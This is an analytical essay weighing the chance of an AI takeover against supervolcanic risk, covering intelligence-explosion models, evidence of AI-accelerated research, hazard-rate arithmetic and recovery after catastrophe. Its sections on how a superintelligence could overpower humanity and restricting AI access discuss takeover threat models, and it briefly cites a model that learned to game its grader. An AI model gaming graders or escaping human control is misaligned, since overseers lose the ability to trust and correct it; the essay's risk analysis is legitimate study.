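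Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of dependable work. It is weaker evidence about the limits of AI, because some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies he studied. Naam discusses both objections. Research can also tolerate failures better than most work, provided somebody can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

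The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

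Forecasts that change this much in three months could change back, and other experts expect slower progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many others remain sceptical.

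### How research could speed itself up

Automating AI research would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Better AI can do more research, but the easy discoveries come first, so later improvements need more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists and AI researchers often use *r* to mean the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far, and capability is how much useful work the software can do on a given set of chips.

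To double capability once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But the AI doing the research is now twice as capable, so the research also gets done twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

*time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

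If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and capability doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. Starting with a doubling that takes a year, the total time is:

*1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4 years*

In theory, capability becomes infinite after 3.4 years. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

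| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |

No real system could follow the first row to its end. The ninth doubling would have to take about three weeks, and developers would have to train and test a new AI system in that time. Software also has some maximum efficiency, at which *r* would fall to zero. The model can therefore support a large burst of progress but not an endless one.

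Progress can still be fast if *r* is below 1. If automation sped up research enough that the first doubling took a month instead of a year, ten doublings at an *r* of 0.8 would take about two years. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore treats the initial speed-up, *r* and the distance to the limits of software as separate quantities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

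### Estimates of *r*

Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a middle value of 1.2. Spreading probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives about a 58% chance that *r* is above 1. Forethought thinks a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but gives only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

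*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the ranges lie on both sides of 1. The data are poor because researchers have only very imperfect measures of the effort that went into past software and the progress that came out of it.

Even a perfect measurement of past progress could be a poor guide to a software explosion, because companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time. During a software explosion, research labour would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed almost the same. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the extra labour might achieve much less than it would with more chips.

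A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that doubling labour alone multiplies effective research effort by the square root of two, about 1.4. The extra speed in the formula falls from 2 to 1.4, and the ratio becomes:

*2^(1/r − 1/2)*

Progress now accelerates only if *r* is above 2. The explosion that would have finished in 3.4 years becomes steady growth of one doubling a year. If experiments limited progress more strictly than this, extra labour would eventually achieve almost nothing.

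Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could still overcome diminishing returns. Better algorithms have historically let the same chips run more experiments and training runs. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. But some discoveries may appear only in very large training runs, which small experiments can't replace.

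A software explosion could begin without new power stations because it would get more out of existing chips. Once software approached its maximum efficiency, further growth would require more chips and electricity, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Robots might build them faster, but they would still have to mine, move and assemble materials.

### Evidence from Anthropic

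The best evidence on whether the feedback has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

An index that combines scores on many tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after the change, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

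METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. For an increase from 1 to 1.9, that means AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Also, an index of test scores can rank models correctly even if equal gains in points don't reflect equal gains in ability.

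Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it has made researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of the progress comes from using more computing power in training, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

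Anthropic's staff report a similar increase of about twelve times, but this is weak confirmation. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

Cotra observes that simple extrapolation from this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But if her calculation is right, ten times the labour produced only twice the progress, and doubling the pace again with the same chips would take at least another fourfold increase in labour. An intelligence explosion would require better AI to keep supplying increases in labour of that size.

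Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimates, separates the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he says the evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than he had thought. He says it also rules out the view, held by some economists, that a shortage of chips would prevent extra labour from helping at all, though the shortage could still become severe a little later. He expects full automation sooner than he did before, but thinks an explosion "still could go either way".

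His distinction is right. Doubling the pace once is compatible with an *r* below 1, since gains could shrink after a large initial speed-up. We could conclude that *r* is above 1 only if the pace kept rising without a matching increase in chips or human staff. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The second premise is therefore quite plausible, but its probability is well below 95%.

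### Thorstad's objections to the growth premise

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI would undergo sustained, accelerating growth until its intelligence exceeded that of humans by orders of magnitude. Sustained acceleration is rare, so he thinks those who predict it need unusually strong evidence, and he finds that Good, Bostrom and others did not provide it. METR's findings are stronger evidence than any of them had, but cover only a year.

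He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This example supports his conclusion less than it seems to. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times in the same period, which gives an *r* of about 5. Ideas did become harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop progress from accelerating if the chips had been doing the research. However, AI software may have lower returns than chips did.

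He also objects that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, research would be only ten times as fast. This is a serious problem for predictions of unlimited acceleration. A defender can reply that AI would take over the slow parts in turn, and that a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

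Thorstad is right that physical limits on chips and energy must eventually stop the growth in AI capabilities. But humanity would be in danger if growth stopped anywhere above the level needed for a takeover, and no known physical law puts the limit near human intelligence.

His last objection is that adding resources may not increase intelligence proportionately. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power could double many times while intelligence rose by a small, equal step each time.

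Whether those steps are small depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. But this doesn't show that intelligence has large effects outside chess, since weather forecasting becomes much harder with each extra day ahead. Together, Thorstad's objections make near-certainty about an explosion unreasonable, though they don't show that one is improbable.

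### How much power superintelligence would bring

Suppose an explosion does happen. The AI would still need to turn intelligence into control over people, weapons and factories.

Faster progress would widen the gap in capability between the leading developer and its rivals. If capability doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems eight times as capable. A check that works when several developers have similar systems could therefore fail during an intelligence explosion.

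The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power. Humans dominate other species through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, not the unaided ability of individual brains. People would also have their own AI.

Intelligence also can't solve every problem. Tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until no forecaster, however intelligent, can predict the weather on a particular day several weeks ahead. Wars and markets may be similarly hard to predict, which would make a long secret plan risky even for a superintelligence.

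The chess comparison in Yudkowsky and Soares leaves out differences in starting resources. Chess players begin with the same pieces. A program that started with only its king couldn't beat a beginner, no matter how well it played. A new AI system starts with whatever access people give it.

Proponents could reply that people are giving AI a great deal of access, and that a superintelligence doesn't need to predict everything if it can respond to surprises better than its opponents. It could also run as millions of copies, so its power would be more like that of a very fast, well-coordinated country than that of one brilliant person. This reply shows that a superintelligence could plausibly overpower humanity, but it doesn't make the third premise nearly certain for every system an intelligence explosion might produce. The explosion could stop early, or people could keep the system away from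 weapons, money and the physical world.

Restricting an AI's access would be difficult, because a company that uses AI to do its research has to give it code, computing power and considerable freedom. The July attack on Hugging Face showed how access given for one purpose can be used to reach something else. But the difficulty depends partly on human decisions, so the growth of intelligence alone doesn't determine the outcome.

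### Whether aligned AI could make the outcome safe

An intelligence explosion would greatly increase an AI's abilities but would not determine how the AI uses them. If the system that started it was aligned, its successors might be too, and people would then have a superintelligence working to prevent a takeover. This would meet Good's condition that the machine be docile, and the explosion could reduce the risks from other AI, pandemics and volcanoes.

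Humans might need to align only the first systems capable of AI research, which could then help align the next ones, rather than solve every alignment problem in advance. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* that an automated researcher can also do safety research. If AI gives researchers ten times as much labour, some of that labour could go into safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan because they think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. People who don't understand the problem would also struggle to tell a real solution from a convincing false one. The o3 experiment somewhat supports this worry, since a model that has learned to get high scores from its grader might produce safety research that only looks good. METR also found that the models that did so well on checkable tasks could not produce a single useful test of AI, and designing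 such tests is a central part of safety work. An explosion might therefore speed up capability research much more than safety research.

Errors could also accumulate. Suppose each generation of AI has a 98% chance of passing on the right goals to the next. After ten generations, the chance that the goals are still right is:

*0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82*

This estimate assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Aligned systems would look for faults in their successors, and a developer could stop when they found one, so the real chance that later systems stay aligned might be much higher. It would be lower if competition gave developers no time to stop, or if one undetected fault in the first system affected every later one.

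The same arithmetic makes near-certain failure hard to defend. To assign the fourth premise a probability of 99%, a person would need to be almost sure that training can't produce good enough goals, that early AI can't help improve them, and that developers won't slow down when they see problems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the first two largely by analogy with evolution. But unlike evolution, developers can test a model, examine some of its internal workings and retrain it to correct a particular goal. Their current methods miss important failures, which justifies serious concern about the fourth premise, but the methods can improve, and even a partly aligned AI might help improve them.

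## Risk this decade, this century and eventually

Someone who calls an AI takeover nearly certain may mean that it will happen within decades, or only that it will happen eventually. The second claim would not distinguish AI from volcanoes, because a super-eruption will almost certainly happen eventually too. At an average rate of one every 15,000 years, the chance of at least one super-eruption is 0.07% in a decade, about 0.7% in a century, 63% in 15,000 years and more than 99% in 100,000 years.

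Which existential risk is larger can also depend on the period considered. Ord puts the risk this century at one in ten from AI and one in ten thousand from super-eruptions, a thousandfold difference. Suppose humanity faces the AI risk only once, this century, while the volcanic risk stays the same in every century. The total volcanic risk would then overtake the AI risk after about 105,000 years and reach 63% over a million years.

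It is easy to convert a volcanic risk estimate from one period to another because the eruption rate hardly changes, but this is much harder for AI. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A 10% risk in every decade would compound to about 65% over a century, but if all the danger came in the first decade, the risk over the century would still be 10%.

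### When an eventual catastrophe is certain

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. To find the chance of surviving a long period, divide it into short intervals and call the hazards in them h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Humanity has to survive every interval, so the probabilities multiply:

*chance of survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …*

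When *h* is small, 1 − *h* is almost equal to e^(−h). Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so:

*chance of survival ≈ e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)) = e^(−H)*

*H* is the cumulative hazard, the sum of all the hazards. It can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. An *H* of 0.01 means a 1% chance of catastrophe, an *H* of 1 means 63%, and an *H* of 5 means 99.3%. If the sum covers the whole future, e^(−H) is the chance of surviving forever, which is zero only if *H* grows without limit.

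The table shows how much risks that start at the same level can differ in the long run. The last row applies Ord's estimate for super-eruptions to every century.

| Chance of catastrophe | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every decade | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% in the first decade, halving each decade | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% in the first decade, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 1% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
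| 1 in 10,000 in every century | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

The hazards in the second row, 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, never add up to more than 2%. *Survival Strategies* (2008) analyses sequences like this. If each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's, the total danger over the entire future equals that of 2.5 years at the starting level. The paper also concludes that the chance of surviving forever is zero unless the yearly chance of survival rises towards 100%.

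The third row shows that catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the hazard shrinks towards zero, because the hazard may shrink too slowly for its sum over time to stay finite. But in this case catastrophe would take about 10³⁰ decades to become more likely than not, vastly longer than the age of the universe, so its eventual certainty is no reason to worry.

### Yampolskiy's argument that safety cannot last

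Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century at 99.9%, according to *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (International Business Times UK, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios) gives his estimate as 99.99%, without a time frame.

Roman Yampolskiy explained his reasoning in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Fridman asked him for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation and, when Yampolskiy asked about the timeframe, suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without bugs on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for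 a century or more while it learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. He said humanity could not recover from extinction the way the victim of an ordinary hack can by getting a new password. Defenders could keep up for a while, he said, but "you cannot do it indefinitely", because they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", but he thinks anything less than 100% safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

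Imperfect safety doesn't imply eventual failure. In the table's second row, every decade carries some risk, yet humanity's total risk is 2%. Perpetual motion is also a poor comparison, because it would break the laws of physics, whereas no known law rules out a system that never fails fatally. The software could have bugs, as long as none led to an irreversible catastrophe. Fridman made a similar point in the interview, calling it a big leap from unintended behaviour to the destruction of civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures are small only because current systems can't do much damage.

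That answer is somewhat convincing, and so is his point about self-modification. If a system keeps changing, people could get something wrong with every new version. If each version had a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk would reach 63% after 1,000 versions and keep rising. His conclusion would then be right, provided the changes never stopped and never became safer.

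But they could become safer. Aligned systems could examine their successors better than people can, and institutions could forbid changes that nobody had checked. AI might also approach the physical limits on its abilities, leaving few important changes to make. None of these is guaranteed, and a safeguard that worked for a century could still fail later. But they show that the hazard could fall fast enough for *H* to stay finite, which would keep the eventual risk below 100%.

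Yampolskiy's figure for this century, a 99.9% chance of extinction, needs a separate argument. It requires an *H* of 6.9, or a risk of about 6.7% every year for a hundred years. If perfect safety is impossible, the yearly risk could be that high, but it could also be a million times lower.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger is manageable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments from Fridman's podcast into their premises, including unstated ones. LeCun's premises are that AI will develop gradually, that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI, as spam filters block unwanted email.

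Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree on what current AI can do. They disagree on how fast AI will improve and on whether people could recover from its failures. Both questions bear on *H*, because faster progress leaves less time to reduce the hazard, and a failure adds to existential risk only if people can't recover from it.

LeCun's reply is better evidence that the hazard is low than that it falls towards zero. He describes attack and defence as a game of cat and mouse, which never ends. If every round carried even a tiny risk of irreversible defeat, *H* would grow without limit, as it does for volcanoes. Countermeasures have also tended to come after the first damage, so his argument from history holds only if people survive the early failures. People survived the Hugging Face attack, but the agents in that case weren't trying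 to take over.

### State risks and transition risks

Whether the hazard from AI will last depends partly on what kind of risk it is. Bostrom distinguished two kinds in *Superintelligence*, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the standard definitions. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from changing to a new condition. Its size depends mainly on how people make the change, not on how long they wait beforehand.

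Super-eruptions are a state risk because the danger lasts as long as humanity lives on a single planet with active volcanoes and gets nearly all its food from plants that need sunlight and warmth. Two centuries in this condition carry about twice the risk of one. The risk would end only if people changed the condition, for example by learning to feed everyone through a volcanic winter.

AI takeover is better described as a risk concentrated in one transition, from a world in which humans are the most capable decision-makers to one in which AI systems are. Humanity can lose control only once, and if it keeps control through the transition, it will have powerful systems that can help stop any later takeover, so the risk should fall. An estimate of 10% for this century may therefore cover nearly all the AI takeover risk there will ever be, whereas the estimate of one in ten thousand for supervolcanoes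 covers only the first century of a risk that continues indefinitely.

However, AI is also partly a state risk. Yampolskiy in effect treats it as one, since he thinks the danger lasts as long as a superintelligence exists. The risk of gradual disempowerment also depends on how much time passes, because people may hand over a little more control each year. Systems that companies already run could also cause a catastrophe even if nobody built a more capable one.

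*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes both kinds of danger in a model of an AI laboratory. Step hazard comes from raising the capability of the laboratory's systems, and state hazard from having systems at their current capability. During a pause, the step hazard stops and the state hazard continues, while researchers learn things that reduce every later hazard. In one worked example, a twelve-month pause lowers the total hazard *H* from 1.386 to 0.511, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The inputs are illustrative, so the example is not a forecast, but it shows that pausing can be worthwhile even when the existing systems are dangerous, as long as the research removes more hazard than the wait adds.

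### What a year's delay would do

Delaying superintelligence would give people longer to make it safe, but would also leave them exposed to volcanoes and other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two effects. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research would steadily reduce this to almost nothing over about 50 years. Each year of delay would therefore cut the AI risk by about one percentage point.

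He used Ord's total for natural risks, which is 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% per year. Nearly all of this is volcanic, since Ord gave the same figure for super-eruptions alone and only one in a million for asteroids. A year's delay would therefore remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At the same rates, if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would cut the AI risk by about 12 percentage points and add about 0.0012 points of natural risk.

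McAleese calls his inputs very uncertain. On his schedule, the risk should have fallen from 50% to about 46% between 2022 and 2026, a change no available test could detect. But the inputs can be badly wrong without reversing the result. The table shows what happens if the AI risk starts at 1% instead of 50% and every super-eruption, at one per 15,000 years, causes an existential catastrophe.

| Assumptions | AI risk removed by a year's delay (percentage points) | Natural risk added (percentage points) | Ratio |
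|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| AI risk starts at 1% | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |
| Every super-eruption is existential | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Both changes | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 3 |

Even with both changes, which are extreme, waiting a year reduces the total risk.

The straight line is less realistic. McAleese thought a growing number of researchers, working on systems ever closer to the final one, would roughly make up for the easy problems running out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects uneven progress, with only moderate gains before the crucial system exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he predicts very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about another year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown.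 If he is right, a year of delay just after developers build the system is worth far more than a year of delay much earlier or later.

Diminishing returns from safety research would not by themselves make volcanoes a reason to hurry AI development. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and each year's research removes 2% of the remaining risk. The yearly benefit would take about 450 years to fall below the 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk that each year adds.

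A more serious problem is that a delay might not make AI safer, because that depends mostly on how people use the time. McAleese counts a year of delay as a year of useful safety research, but careful developers could stop while careless ones caught up. He points out that computer chips would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more organisations could afford to build a superintelligence and the race between them could get worse. If a badly designed pause raised the AI risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point, the increase would be a hundred times the natural risk from the extra year.

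Other human activities add far more risk during a delay than volcanoes do. On Ord's estimates, nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar state risks add up to about 0.003% per year. Engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies add about 8% over the century, or 0.08% per year if the risk is constant. That is 800 times the natural risk, but only about a twelfth of the one-point benefit McAleese expects from waiting. He therefore thinks the best argument for speed is that a safe superintelligence could protect people from these technologies.

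Some people suspect that the background danger is higher than Ord's figures. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes, reports Bostrom's view that the state risks before superintelligence are low compared with the risk of the transition, and raises the "Great Filter" as a counterargument. The Great Filter is a hypothesised obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading through space, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, waiting could be more dangerous than it seems. But super-eruptions are unlikely to be that obstacle, since humans have already lived through about 20 of them.

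Bostrom counts a much larger cost of delay by looking at people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and ageing. He supposes that success would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfied:

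*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. When he accounts for progress in safety, he often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper, so we can't use the 97% threshold to answer the question about existential risk. An existential catastrophe is so bad largely because it would deprive humanity of its future, which ordinary deaths, though terrible, don't do. Even for living people alone, the case for haste is weaker than the threshold suggests. About 62 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. That is slightly less than the one percentage point of risk to everyone that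 McAleese thinks a year's delay would remove.

### Safe AI as protection against volcanoes

McAleese thinks an aligned superintelligence could reduce or eliminate the danger from supervolcanoes by inventing protective technology or by helping people settle in space so that civilisation would continue if the Earth were ruined. A safe AI transition could therefore end a state risk that would otherwise accumulate for as long as people stayed on Earth.

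Eliminating all supervolcanic risk this century would lower existential risk by one in ten thousand on Ord's estimate, far too little to justify a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, or even a 1% risk. At that rate, the same protection over a million years would prevent a 63% chance of catastrophe, provided people found no other way to protect themselves.

Binder's *a simple model of agi deployment risk* (2021) shows how both facts can hold. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct, so Binder concludes that people should launch a superintelligence sooner or later however dangerous it is. This is a direct challenge to Yampolskiy's advice in the interview that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". The best time to launch depends on how fast the AI risk, *r*, is falling. If it falls by a fraction *c* each year and the background risk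 is *b* per year, waiting a little longer raises the chance of success by a fraction *c × r ÷ (1 − r)* and costs *b*. The two are equal when:

*r = b ÷ (b + c)*

If the background risk is 0.1% per year and the AI risk falls by 10% per year, people should launch a superintelligence when the AI risk reaches about 1%. If super-eruptions were the only other danger, the background risk would be one in a million per year, and people should wait until the AI risk was about one in 100,000. Starting from 10%, that would take roughly 90 years, during which the volcanic risk would add up to less than one in ten thousand. Super-eruptions are therefore a reason to want safe AI eventually, but they give little reason to build it sooner. People could also use those years to prepare for a volcanic winter without a superintelligence's help, which would lower the background risk and make it worth waiting even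 longer.

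## What could be recovered after each catastrophe

A super-eruption may continue for years, with breaks, but it ends, and its acid haze then clears from the stratosphere within a few years. After that, nothing opposes the survivors' efforts to rebuild. An AI system that had taken over could keep preventing recovery for as long as it existed. Much of the case for ranking AI takeover as the larger existential risk depends on this difference.

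Suppose a completed takeover were as likely this century as a super-eruption, at 0.67%. Ord's estimate implies that about one super-eruption in 70 would be an existential catastrophe, whereas nearly every takeover would be one. The existential risk from AI would be more than 60 times as large as the risk from super-eruptions. The gap would be smaller if civilisation often failed to recover from eruptions, or if people could often reverse a takeover.

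### Feeding people through a volcanic winter

How far civilisation fell after an eruption would depend largely on how many people could eat during the cold years. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models a severe nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. It concludes that the world could potentially feed everyone if countries kept trading and quickly expanded production of "resilient foods", which need little sunlight. The researchers work with ALLFED, an organisation that promotes emergency foods. A volcanic winter would probably be shorter than the one modelled, and so easier to get through.

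*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found no life-threatening deficiencies in diets based on cheap resilient foods, provided there was enough of them, but predicts mass starvation if nobody prepares. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that even with no farming at all, the United States could probably feed itself on industrial foods, chiefly bacteria grown on natural gas, if it had some advance warning. Companies already grow such bacteria for animal feed. But Willis and colleagues describe the monitoring of supervolcanoes as inadequate, so an eruption might come without that warning.

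Farmers could also plant hardier crops. After Tambora erupted in 1815, frosts struck parts of the United States in June and August. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* recommends autumn-sown cereals such as winter wheat, which make better use of early spring.

Trade is the weakest part of these plans. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that a severe loss of sunlight could cut many countries' food imports by 50% to 100%. The cooperation that Rivers and colleagues rely on is therefore likely to be most strained when people need it.

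Stockpiles would help most with a moderate shortage. If the food supply fell 11% short of what people needed for five years, the total shortfall would be:

*8 billion people × 2,100 kilocalories × 365 days × 5 years × 11% ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ kilocalories*

A reserve of about a billion tonnes of grain would equal a third of a normal year's cereal harvest worldwide, and governments could build it up over a decade or two. If the models that predict the strongest cooling are right and most harvests fail for several years, no realistic reserve would be enough, and survival would depend on resilient foods, which can still be produced in those conditions.

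### How few survivors would be enough

If these measures failed, humanity could still recover from a very small number of people. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several hereditary diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

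Disease, drought or a failed harvest could wipe out a population that small, so more people would be needed for safety. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She considers extinction very unlikely after a catastrophe that kills 90% of people and severely cools the climate, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% die.

Her main reason is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, and humanity dies out only if every group does. Suppose there are *n* groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out independently of the others. Then:

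*chance of extinction = 0.99ⁿ*

The table applies this to eight million survivors.

| How the survivors are divided | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 8,000 groups of 1,000 | practically zero |
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

The last two rows are less alarming than they look, because a group of 100,000 or a million people is very unlikely to have a 99% chance of dying out.

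The calculation's weak point, which Rodriguez acknowledges, is that it assumes each group's survival is independent of the others'. Unlike a local drought, a volcanic winter would affect every group in the same years. If there were a 1% chance of cold severe enough to kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 1% however many groups there were. Still, the tropics would stay warmer than the far north, and people on coasts could fish.

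Survivors would also need skills that most people lack. The more than 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Many city dwellers would be just as helpless, but Rodriguez expects leftover food and goods to keep some of them alive for one to ten years while they learn. Many of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers already know how to live without industry.

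### Whether industry would return

If a few million survivors farmed by hand forever, humanity would avoid extinction but lose most of what it could become. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates how long people would take to return to industry if they had to start again as hunter-gatherers, by adding up typical times for three stages.

| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
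|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Archaeology of the Near East and past population declines |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Histories of 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming |

Recovery would take about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This estimate assumes that each stage of recovery happens and that conditions are good, including a stable, warm climate. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely, because complex states have arisen independently several times. He is much less sure that industry would return, since it arguably began only once, in Britain.

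Survivors of an eruption would probably start rebuilding from a much better position than hunter-gatherers. Ash and cold would leave most of the world's books, tools and buildings intact, and the Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic holds more than a million seed samples, according to Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They also discuss "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. Ladish (2020) expects a full recovery from collapse within a few decades to a couple of centuries, and thinks functioning states would matter more than archives.

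Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years. They assumed recovery from a collapse takes at most about a century. In their model, resources always return after a fixed delay, so it can't show whether a real civilisation would recover and is more useful for comparing the effects of different policies. The results depended most on how fast a civilisation used up its resources and what share of them came back after a collapse.

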